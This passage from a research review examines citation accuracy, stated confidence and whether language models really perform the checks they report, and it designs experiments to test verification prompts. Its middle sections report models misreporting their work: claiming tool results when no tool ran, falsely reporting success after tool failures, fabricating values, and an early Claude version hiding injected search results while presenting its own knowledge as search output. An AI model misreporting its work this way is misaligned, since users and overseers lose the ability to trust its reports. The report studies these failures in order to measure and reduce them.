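Even then the answer could be false. Liu's annotators judged whether each statement was true "according to" the cited pages. By that test, an old guidebook that gives 57 deaths for the Forth Bridge fully supports the claim that 57 workers died. The source may even be satire. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports that Perplexity relied partly on a satirical column to explain why people dislike Tesla, without mentioning that it was satire.

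*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Citation recall and precision deal with the first two. The third depends on the kind of source and its date, so the format includes the publisher and the date.

An incomplete answer can also get high citation scores. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested answers that consisted of the first two sentences of the top search result, with a citation to that result. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the answers left out much of the requested information.

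### Early tests of engines and prompts

Liu's team audited four search engines that write answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. In early 2023, they gave each one 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, Reddit questions and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Human annotators found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

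Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96). A correlation so close to −1 probably compares the averages of the four engines, which would mean it is based on four data points. Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant.

Gao's team built ALCE, a benchmark with three sets of 1,000 questions, to test ways of prompting for citations without fine-tuning. The table shows ChatGPT's results on ambiguous factual questions and on requests for explanations. Correctness here means the share of the expected facts that the answer contained.

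| | Factual: correctness | Factual: citation recall | Explanations: correctness | Explanations: citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages in the prompt | 40.4 | 73.6 | 12.0 | 51.1 |
| Ten summaries in the prompt | 43.3 | 68.9 | 12.5 | 51.5 |
| Searches while writing | 32.4 | 58.3 | 13.4 | 45.6 |
| Answer from memory, citations added later | 38.3 | 26.7 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Five passages, best of four answers | 40.2 | 84.8 | 11.4 | 69.3 |

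The answers from memory contained more of the expected facts in the explanations, but their citations were by far the worst. A program had attached the most similar passage to each sentence after it was written, and often no passage matched closely enough to support the sentence. So an answer can be more informative but harder to check.

Choosing the best of four answers raised citation recall most, partly because the program chose by the same automatic score shown in the table. Human judges found smaller gains, from 75% to 79% on factual questions and from 51% to 60% on explanations. Gao's team also found that fuller instructions improved citations in models trained to follow instructions.

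Later work suggests that adding citations after writing the answer can work well if the evidence is available. In Soni and Demner-Fushman's *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2026), three open models answered patients' questions from excerpts of hospital records and cited individual sentences. One prompt asked for the answer and citations together, another asked for the answer first and then the citations, and a third supplied only sentences that a program had picked for their similarity to the question. On 100 test cases, answering first did best on most measures for all three models, and the preselected sentences did worst.

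The best score for choosing evidence was still only 51.8%. The researchers call this score factuality, but it is an F1 score that measures how well the cited sentences match those that clinicians had marked as essential, not whether the answer is true.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) also reports an advantage for citing afterwards. Human judges rated 78% of those answers correct, compared with 69% when the model cited as it wrote. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, citing afterwards covered more of what needed a citation (74%, compared with 27%) but was correct less often (75%, compared with 94%). A reasonable compromise is a prompt that has the model gather the documents, write the answer from them, and then add the links and quotations in a separate step, in which it may also delete claims.

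### Recent audits

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest audits of cited answers. A program called SourceCheckup compared 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50–90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the program agreed with a consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

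The two GPT-4o figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in the same answers. If 30% of statements lacked support at random, only about 17% of answers with five statements would have full support (0.7⁵), but more than half of all answers did. Unless most answers were very short, one bad citation is a sign that the same answer contains others.

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine search engines and research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. About half were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and the rest came from experts in various fields. A language model judged whether each source supported each statement. These are the results from August 2025 for the research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search:

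| System | Sources listed per answer | Relevant statements with no supporting source | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, web search | 13.5 | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

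An answer with many sources could still be poorly supported. YouChat listed the most sources but left two thirds of them uncited, and three quarters of its relevant statements had no support from any of them.

The exact ranking is doubtful, though. The judge agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks), and the program could not read about 15% of the links, so some statements may have had support behind a paywall. Perplexity gave roughly six citations per answer, and more than half supposedly supported their statements, yet almost none of its relevant statements had any support. These figures are consistent only if nearly all the supported statements were irrelevant to the question. For GPT-5's deep research mode, three different measures are all exactly 87.5%, which is an unlikely coincidence. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not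 50.3%.

Other tests give higher figures for some of these products. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which 78% of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94% of those from Claude with search were accurate.

A claim without a citation can still be supported. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) separates claims that the material does not support from supported claims that lose their citations when one part of a research agent passes its notes to another. The reader can't check either kind, but keeping each link next to its claim from the first notes onward should keep citations from being lost.

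For the EBU study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in mid-2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, significant sourcing problems in 31%, and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three ranged from 15% to 24%.

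Quotation marks were not a reliable sign of accuracy. Of 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity listed three quotations from the dispute. It appears to have invented two of them. In the third, it changed a union leader's complaint about "savage pay cuts" to one about "drastic pay reductions". A reader who searched the cited pages for the three quotations would not have found any of them.

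Every question in the EBU study began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made good sourcing harder. The judges also worked for organizations with an interest in the outcome, since the EBU wants more control over how AI companies use its members' content. Still, the share of answers with a significant problem in the BBC's own results fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The products have changed since, so the audits are better evidence of the kinds of error to look for than of current error rates.

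These audits measured how often citations fail in finished products. None of them compared an ordinary prompt with one that asked for exact quotations and a list of unconfirmed claims, so they don't show how much that format would help.

### Confidence stated on request

A confidence level is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten claims marked 90% are right. If a model marks 100 claims "90%" and only 60 are right, a reader who relies on the label will accept 40 false claims while expecting about ten. If a model gives every claim the same label, the reader also can't use the labels to decide which ones to check.

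Zhang and Gao's test on news claims gives weak, indirect evidence that a model's stated confidence is related to whether its answers are correct. Searching only when GPT-3.5 reported doubt took about a quarter of the searches but gave most of the gain. If the reports had been random, those searches should have given only about a quarter of the gain. But Zhang and Gao didn't directly compare the reports with whether each answer was correct.

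In the 2025 audits, Venkit's team had a language model rate how confident the answers to the 168 debate questions sounded. Perplexity's ordinary search used very confident language in more than 90% of its answers, although over 83% gave only one side of the debate. For the research agents, fewer than 20% of answers were both one-sided and very confident. These results show that the products differ in tone, but not whether their confident answers are more often correct. The audits also didn't ask the products to state a confidence level.

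The EBU's journalists also complained of the assistants' misplaced confidence. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. Two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days, but when asked why they had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that this had not happened and suggested that the user was thinking of a film.

These results don't justify treating a model's "95%" as a probability. The format includes a reason because the reader can check it. With "high: report from the time", the reader can check the date of the newspaper, and "medium: older books give 57" shows a disagreement that a percentage would leave out.

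### What readers do with sources and checking tools

In a Penn State experiment, 477 people each asked a chatbot a health question, and the chatbot always answered with false information. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* varied how conversational the chatbot was and what it offered for checking: nothing, a small warning icon, a button that people had to click, or an optional button.

McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the more conversational version more credible, even for claims as wild as ginger being more effective than chemotherapy. The warning icon did not change this. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify, and nearly half did so when they had the choice.

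People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, although the compulsory button partly addresses this. A bigger limitation is that all the information was false, so the experiment can't show whether checking helped people tell true answers from false ones or just made them more suspicious of everything.

Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem by making their chatbot answer correctly half the time. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, along with the chatbot's answer to each, links to its sources and a web search button. Participants could also use any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

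Participants rarely followed the chatbot's links, which made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. Whether participants checked answers depended mainly on the person, as 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open these pages, and participants overall were no more likely to open them when the chatbot was wrong. Participants also agreed with its wrong answers more often when it used a warm style, with emojis and friendly remarks.

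Visiting more web pages was not associated with better answers, but consulting other AI tools was. The study was not a fair test of web search, because the researchers had picked questions with confusing sources and taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a reader looking for a page that agreed with the chatbot could easily find one. The pay, £0.10 per question on top of an hourly rate, also gave people less reason to check than a decision about their own health would.

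Visible sources can therefore help the people who open them, but those who trust the chatbot most are the least likely to do so. For readers who don't open them, the links may mainly make the answer look well sourced. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster in the EBU study, described "ceremonial citations" that give an impression of thorough research but don't support the claims. Such citations probably lead readers to trust answers more than they should, but neither experiment compared answers with and without links, so the size of that effect is unknown.

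Despite this risk, answers should still include sources, but checking them should be quicker. A reader who opens only one link should choose the claim their decision depends on and search the page for the quoted sentence. If the sentence isn't there, the reader has reason to distrust the rest of the answer too, because unsupported claims tended to cluster in the same answers in the SourceCheckup results. For readers who open no links, a prompt could ask the model to put the list of unconfirmed claims at the top. The failure of the warning icon suggests that a general caution does little. A list that says which claims are doubtful might do better, but Liao and Sundar did not test one.

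## Finding out whether the model carried out the steps

A language model writes "I verified this" the same way it writes everything else, one probable token after another, so it can produce the sentence without having checked anything. A prompt that demands a verified answer makes the sentence more likely, whether or not it also leads the model to check.

Searches leave better evidence than checks from memory. To search, the model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. Other software carries out the request, returns the result and records both in a log that the model doesn't write. A check from memory leaves no such record, because it consists only of the model writing an answer to a verification question. Readers can establish at most that the model wrote that answer before the final version, and that the final version depends on it.

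### What a reported check can mean

Suppose the draft names Thomas Bouch as the designer of the Forth Bridge, and the model reports that it has checked the claim. Any of these may have happened:

| The check was | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Executed and used | It answered the question afresh with "Fowler and Baker" and corrected the final answer. |
| Executed but ignored | It answered "Fowler and Baker" but left Bouch in the final answer. |
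| Written only to confirm | It wrote "Thomas Bouch: agree" without reconsidering the name. |
| Reported but never executed | It wrote "all claims checked" without answering a question or running a search. |

If the draft had been right, all four would have ended in the same correct answer, so a test that scores only final answers can't distinguish them.

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, measured how often models reach correct answers without carrying out the prescribed steps. They gave four models written business procedures that listed the tools to call before reaching a decision. In a procedure for vetting business customers, 31–49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that had skipped the prescribed checks. Across 12 procedures, such answers made up 2.1–4.5% of all runs. They counted a run as skipping the checks only if it called fewer than half of the expected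 tools, so these figures leave out runs that missed only one or two.

A more detailed prompt can make it easier for a model to skip the checks. When Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures with exact thresholds and rules, DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy rose from 61% to 83%, but the share of its correct answers reached without the checks also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. They suggest that the clearer rules let the model infer the answer without calling the tools.

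### Comparing reported searches with the tool log

The first test is to read the log. If a chatbot lists its searches, a user can match each check it reports to a search. A developer can have a program do the matching.

Reading only a model's answers is a poor substitute for checking its logs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared the logs of 13 models with their answers to tasks about weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Three people also scored 100 of the runs without seeing the correct results, and they disagreed with the log-based scores on 18. The recorded results supported the log-based score in 16 of these runs and the people's score in none. In eight of the 18, the model described a plausible result without running any tool.

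In 0–42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the model reported tool results although no tool had run. The surrounding software caused much of this. In nearly all of these runs by the commercial models, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and stopped before running the call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% with its standard interface for tool calls. Most of the models are now old, so we can infer little about current products from these rates. The cause still matters because a single-message verification prompt also lets a model write its conclusion before any result has come back.

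A log can also show that a search ran and failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models a user's request and a failed tool result, such as a web page that timed out or a missing attachment. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of the replies falsely reported success. The rate was 34% for Claude Sonnet 5, 25% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 6% for the much older Llama 3.1 8B, so newer models were not more reliable in this test.

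Models made most of these false reports when users pressured them. Among the first three models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate of false reports was 85% when the user demanded a choice between options. It was also high when the user wanted the failure hidden, but close to zero for neutral requests.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found that a model can fabricate even when the request is neutral. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance, using a tool that never returned a usable one. When the result carried an error message, the model reported the failure every time. When the result was marked "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of the replies either gave a value or invented a reason for withholding it. The paper calls both dishonest, though a model that repeats a garbled value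 may have misread the result. A web search that returns irrelevant pages resembles the second case, because the search appears to have worked but the pages don't settle the claim.

### A search that the model ran and ignored

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its November 2025 report on testing the model, describes a case where the model ran a check and ignored the result. An early version of the model searched for news about interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. Another model, acting as a tester, supplied fake results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The system prompt said that the user would not see the raw results. Claude then wrote a cheerful summary of recent progress from what it already knew, as if it had come from the search.

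The model was right not to believe the stories, but it hid them from the user and presented its own knowledge as search results. Anthropic blames training that teaches models to disregard prompt injections, which are instructions or false information planted in tool results to manipulate a model. Measurements of the model's internal activity support this explanation: while it wrote the summary, patterns associated with ignoring prompt injections were active, along with one that the researchers interpret as "holding back one's true thoughts". They found similar combinations in several other training conversations.

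Anthropic reported two such omissions, including this one, both in unfinished versions of the model, so they can't be used to estimate how often the released model does the same. Counting searches would not have revealed the problem here, because the log contained a real search. Only someone who compared the search results with the summary would have noticed it.

### Planting errors in the draft

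It is harder to tell whether a model really carried out a check when the check only confirms its answer. Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of the rechecks in reasoning models leave the answer unchanged. These rechecks aren't necessarily empty, since a careful check of a correct answer should also confirm it. On the easiest of their five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B got 97.4% of the final answers right, so there was little for a recheck to correct.

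A tester can check whether the model carried out the steps by planting errors in known places. The tester takes 100 factual claims that a reliable source confirms, changes a name, date or number in 50 of them, and leaves the other 50 as controls. Without the controls, a model that marked every claim as wrong would get a perfect score. The tester then gives the model each claim as its draft, runs the checking steps and keeps the log.

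Invented results might look like this:

| | 50 planted errors | 50 correct controls |
|---|---|---|
| Check found a conflict, and the model changed the claim | 24 | 4 |
| Check found a conflict, but the model kept the claim | 6 | 6 |
| Check agreed with the claim | 15 | 37 |
| Model reported a check, but none took place | 5 | 3 |

The model carried out 92 of the 100 checks it reported. It detected 30 of the 50 planted errors (60%) and wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 controls (20%). A model that flagged claims at random would flag about the same share of both groups, so the 40-point gap is evidence of real checking. With only 50 claims in each group, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, and the true false alarm rate anywhere from 11% to 33%.

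The other rows show where the procedure fails. The model detected six errors but left them in its final answer, which a stricter final step might prevent. Another 15 errors remained because its check wrongly confirmed them. The counts don't show whether the model copied the draft or tried to recall the fact and made the same mistake. Running those 15 questions in a new conversation, without the draft, would help tell these apart. If the model then answers a question correctly, seeing the draft probably caused the original mistake.

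The even split also makes the flags look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. In this test, three quarters of the flagged claims were false. If 100 of every 1,000 claims in real drafts were false, a model with the same error rates would flag 60 of those and 180 of the 900 correct ones, so only a quarter of the flagged claims would be false.

Planted errors are probably easier for a model to catch than its own, as they were in Tsui's experiments. A better test uses wrong answers that the same model gave to the same questions in earlier runs. For example, planting "Thomas Bouch" is useful if the model has given that answer before, but planting a name as implausible as "Napoleon" would show very little.

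### Altering the result of a check

The next test is whether the final answer depends on the checks. The revised prompt with two conversations makes this easy to test, because the user copies the answers from one conversation to the other and can change an answer before pasting it. For example, if the second conversation gives 1890 as the year the bridge opened, the user pastes in 1887 instead.

Step 5 should then mark a conflict between the draft and the new answer. If the model writes "agree", it did not compare them. If it marks the conflict but keeps 1890 and explains that 1887 looks wrong, it has used the result sensibly, so the tester should read the comparison as well as the final year. The reverse test leaves a false claim in the draft and supplies the correct answer, which the model should adopt.

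Gurram did something similar with tools. After a model wrote its first tool call, the software changed one detail, such as the city in a weather request from London to Manchester. Each altered run was paired with an unaltered run of the same task. In the 376 pairs where the altered run's calls ran without errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% without the change to 71.0% with it, so the answers depended on what the tools returned.

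Changing a check's result barely affected two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, over all their pairs. They rarely completed a tool call, so the change had little to affect, and the small effect is weak evidence of good judgement. A model's answer may stay the same when a check's result changes because the model never read the result.

The test also exposed the opposite weakness, that a model can use its checks faithfully and still pass on a wrong result without detecting the error. Altering the call turned 286 correct answers into wrong ones, and in 157 of these cases the model never repeated the call with the right details.

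### Removing the checking step

The last test is to delete the checking steps, run the same questions again and compare the final answers. If the answers stay the same, the model may have carried out the checks, but they did not affect the answers.

Kang and colleagues' early-stopping experiment was a test of this kind. In one version, a small model stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as a first answer appeared, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the easiest set, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so errors more than doubled. Rechecking therefore made some difference, although the small model may sometimes have stopped the reasoning in the wrong place.

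Extra text can improve accuracy by itself, as Gekhman's team found, so a drop in accuracy after removing the checks does not prove that their content mattered. A fair comparison replaces the checks with other text of similar length.

### Why long procedures lose steps

Models tend to obey fewer of their instructions as the list grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid and an exact closing sentence. A program checked every rule. The table shows how often three of the models followed all of them:

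| Essays that followed every rule (%) | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |

This measure is harsh because one missed rule fails the whole essay. If misses were independent, Claude Sonnet 5's scores would mean that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time when given 10 rules and about 96.5% of the time when given 40. A model can therefore follow nearly every instruction and still almost always miss at least one. Whether the rules were laid out as a list, a table or plain prose made no reliable difference.

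A verification prompt with six steps can require many more than six tasks, because several of the steps apply to every claim. For a draft with 15 claims, the model has to write 15 questions, answer them and make 15 comparisons, which is 45 tasks.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could carry out a sequence of steps, as a list of checks requires. The steps were simple arithmetic, and each used earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Among models that showed their work, the share of steps completed correctly before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. Many of the failed attempts contained fewer steps than the procedure required or gave no answer at all. The models almost never recovered after giving a wrong first answer. Performance should fall less steeply as a verification prompt gets longer,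 because skipping one fact-check leaves the others intact, whereas an arithmetic mistake affects every later step that uses the result.

### Separate calls and required fields

One remedy is to give the model one step at a time instead of the whole procedure. In Schabert and Peters's experiment, a program waited for the model to report the result of each step before sending the next. Correct answers reached without doing the checks fell to 0.2–0.3% of all runs. In the procedure for vetting business customers, they fell from 31–49% of correct answers to 0–8%.

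This method costs 2.1–2.9 times as much, and it lowered the overall accuracy of the three larger models by 2.5 to 4.7 points. It did worst on procedures with many branches, where a model benefits from seeing what comes later. It is also better at keeping a model from skipping steps wholesale than from missing a single one. When the researchers required every expected tool to have run, two of the four models did slightly worse with separate steps than with the full prompt. The program moves to the next step when the model reports that it has finished, so someone still has to check those reports against the log.

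A less demanding method is to require specific fields in the answer. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, an instruction not to claim unsupported success reduced false reports from 22.8% to 9.3%. A format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced them to 0.8%, and to zero for Claude Sonnet 5. The wording also changed, so the fields may not account for the whole reduction.

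Sethi and colleagues come closer to isolating what helps. When they told the model to begin each answer with a line marking the retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED", dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. With two other instructions, which told the model to verify the tool's result but gave it no way to report failure, the rates were 4.5% and 6.5%. A model that must answer seems to need an explicit way to report failure instead. In both studies every tool result was a failure, so neither shows how often a model with these fields would report failure after a successful search.

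The search prompt from earlier could therefore require a status line for each claim, before the verdict:

- FOUND, followed by the query and the link
- NOTHING USABLE, followed by the query
- NOT RUN

The last option lets the model truthfully report a skipped step. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training models to make similar admissions. With a prompt alone, the model can still report a check it didn't run. Because the status line includes the query, a program can search the tool log for it and mark the claim as unchecked if it isn't there.

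## Designing an experiment to test a verification prompt

Even when a log shows that a model carried out its checks, its answers may be no more accurate than they would have been without the verification prompt. To find out whether the prompt helps, a tester has to compare the same model's answers to the same questions with and without it. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes experiments like this, which test a claim that could turn out false, from the more common practice of adjusting a prompt until it works well on one task.

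"This prompt reduces hallucinations" is too vague to turn out false. A testable version names the model, the questions, the prompt it has to beat and the measure. It also needs a separate hypothesis for each result that the prompt might produce:

1. On 1,000 short factual questions, the model scores higher with the verification prompt than with a placebo prompt, which demands a similar amount of writing but contains no checking steps.
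2. The model carries out at least 90% of the checks it reports, and it flags a larger share of false claims than of true ones.
3. Readers who have five minutes per answer correctly confirm or refute more of its claims than they do with answers from the placebo prompt.

The planted errors described above can show whether the model really checks. To test verifiability, citation recall and precision can substitute for timing real readers and take less effort to measure. Whether the answers become truer is the hardest of the three to establish, because a prompt can raise the score for reasons unrelated to checking.

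### What to compare the prompt with

Each arm of the experiment uses one version of the prompt. Five arms cover the main alternatives, and all begin with the same question and the same explanation of how the answer earns or loses points.

| Arm | Further instructions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | None |
| Accuracy request | Be accurate and do not guess |
| Placebo | Draft an answer, list its sentences, put each into plainer words, write a final version |
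| Steps in one prompt | Draft an answer, list its claims, write and answer a question about each, compare, correct |
| Steps in separate calls | The same steps, but a program sends the questions without the draft |

Comparing the verification arm with the ordinary arm shows how much a user would gain in total. Many models now recheck their answers unasked, so the comparison measures what the verification steps add to the checking a model already does. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 checks its own work better than earlier models, and that verification instructions written for those models make it check too much.

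A verification prompt may also just make the model more cautious, and the accuracy request tests for that. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 questions. A plain instruction about abstaining kept both models from answering any question they should have declined, but both also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. If a verification prompt produces the same pattern, its steps have added nothing beyond the effect of a plain instruction.

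The placebo controls for the effect of extra text. Meaningless filler raised accuracy in the experiment by Gekhman's team, and some studies of honesty have found that even unrelated examples in a prompt can make answers more truthful. The placebo works only if the model writes about as much as it does when checking, so the tester has to count the tokens, including any hidden reasoning, rather than rely on a reasoning setting. When *Scientific Agents* (2026) requested minimal reasoning from a model, the provider kept returning reasoning tokens, and the planned comparison could not be used to answer the intended question.

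With long answers, the placebo should also control for the number of claims, because an answer with fewer claims usually contains fewer false ones, whichever claims the model removes. The tester can run a pilot to measure how much the verification prompt shortens answers, then write a placebo that tells the model to cut the least important sentences until its answers are equally short. If the verification prompt still leaves fewer false claims, it must be helping the model choose better which claims to remove.

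Putting sentences into plainer words might lead the model to notice a mistake, which would make the placebo a weak form of checking. Reading a sample of the placebo answers shows how often this happens. A few such corrections don't matter much, but many would make the experiment underestimate the effect of the verification steps.

Comparing a single prompt with separate calls shows whether hiding the draft helps. Both arms should use the same wording for the questions and the comparison step, so that a difference in wording can't explain the result.

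### Separating the steps from the search

Search needs a two-by-two comparison, in which the model works with and without steps, and with and without search. Invented accuracy figures might look like this:

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 60% | 75% |
| Steps | 62% | 82% |

A tester who compared only the first and last cells would credit the prompt with 22 points, although search alone accounts for 15. The steps add 2 points without search and 7 with it. This 5-point difference is the interaction, and it suggests that the steps help mainly by improving the searches. Detecting an interaction takes roughly twice as many questions as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because the estimate combines the random variation of two comparisons.

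Both search arms need the same search engine to be comparable. For the same reason, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave every model the same engine and the same description of it in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of four factuality tests from Google. The average number of searches per question still ranged from 3.2 to 4.7 across models. Steps that include a query for each claim will probably increase the number, so a further arm could tell the model to make just as many searches without giving it any steps. That would show whether the steps lead to better searches or only to more of them.

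A tester also has to record which model answered. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 with a mechanism that passes messages flagged as a safety risk to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The older model took over in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions. If one arm's wording triggers the mechanism more often, the experiment partly compares two models rather than two prompts.

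### Choosing the questions

Five kinds of question test different things:

| Kind | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual | In what year did the Forth Bridge open? | Whether the check corrects single facts |
| Long answer | Write a short history of the Forth Bridge. | Whether it finds false claims among true ones |
| False premise | When did trains first cross Thomas Bouch's Forth Bridge? | Whether the model notices that nobody built Bouch's design |
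| Unanswerable | What did the bridge's youngest riveter eat on his first day? | Whether the model admits that it does not know |
| Later than the training data | Who won an election held last week? | Whether search supplies new facts |

Short questions are the easiest to grade, but *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the original SimpleQA, leaves open whether improvement on short answers carries over to long ones. A verification prompt may well work differently on long answers, since only they contain many claims to separate.

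For long answers, the same program should split every arm's text into claims, and the tester should report correct and false claims separately. Awarding a point for each true claim would reward padding. Cheng and colleagues avoid this in their test on images by having people first list the essential facts for each question. An answer passes only if it covers those facts and contradicts nothing. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essentials more often than GPT-5 (68% against 60%), but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (65% against 57%). The same kind of list would work for a long text answer, such as a history of a bridge.

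Just as planted errors need correct controls, questions with false premises should be paired with questions whose premises are true, such as "When did trains first cross the bridge designed by Fowler and Baker?", and unanswerable questions should be paired with answerable ones. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* also reports a test in which the model was supposed to decline all 100 items, so a program that always declined would have scored 100%.

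Questions about recent events, such as last week's election, test whether a model without search correctly answers "not known" when its training data can't contain the answer. Such questions soon become outdated. *Do I Really Know?* used the November 2025 release of FreshQA, a regularly updated question set, but models trained since then may have learned those answers. A tester in late 2026 would have to write new questions or find a newer release.

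### Which benchmarks still leave room

An experiment can't show an improvement if the model already answers nearly everything correctly. These are the best published results for the main candidates:

| Benchmark | Task | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 short questions, no search | F1 55.6% | September 2025 |
| FACTS Parametric | 2,104 short questions, no search | 76.4% correct | December 2025 |
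| FACTS Search | 1,884 questions that need search | 83.8% correct | December 2025 |
| FACTS Grounding | Long answers based on a supplied document | 74.2% | December 2025 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Specialist questions, no search | 79% correct | October 2026 version |

AA-Omniscience is the benchmark with the clearest current evidence that it still separates models. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The best net score was 4.8 when Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and Claude Fable 5 reached 40 the following June. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, creating *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads this harder version with 67.

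At that pace, the 2025 figures for the other benchmarks are a poor guide to today's best models. A pilot with the ordinary prompt on a hundred questions would show how many errors remain. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports almost perfect results once a model can use tools, so the benchmark suits only the arms without search. FACTS Grounding measures agreement with a supplied document, not truth.

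A check can look more useful on difficult questions than it would be in ordinary use because, as the error equation showed, it helps only above a certain starting error. These benchmarks are designed to contain questions that models get wrong. FACTS Parametric kept only questions that five strong open models had all failed. FACTS Search removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, so a two-by-two comparison on FACTS Search will exaggerate the value of search. An experiment should therefore include a random sample of questions that people actually ask, with their ordinary share of easy ones.

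The questions may also have leaked into the training data, which would raise the scores in every arm and leave fewer errors to correct. Epoch AI says on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that it suspects this of Qwen3-Max-Instruct. There is no sign that publishing some of the AA-Omniscience questions has helped models, since the average difference between scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points across 86 models.

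### Scoring that does not reward guessing

If a correct answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in their 2025 paper and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and stating it in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

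t / (1 − t) points.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is positive only when p is above 0.75. An answer with a 90% chance of being right is worth 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience, and at t = 0.9 it is 9.

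The choice of threshold can decide which method wins. In one comparison in *Do I Really Know?*, the small model Qwen2.5-3B answered trivia questions either in the ordinary way or only when several sampled answers agreed. The scores below apply the rule to the paper's percentages:

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, t = 0.5 | Score, t = 0.75 |
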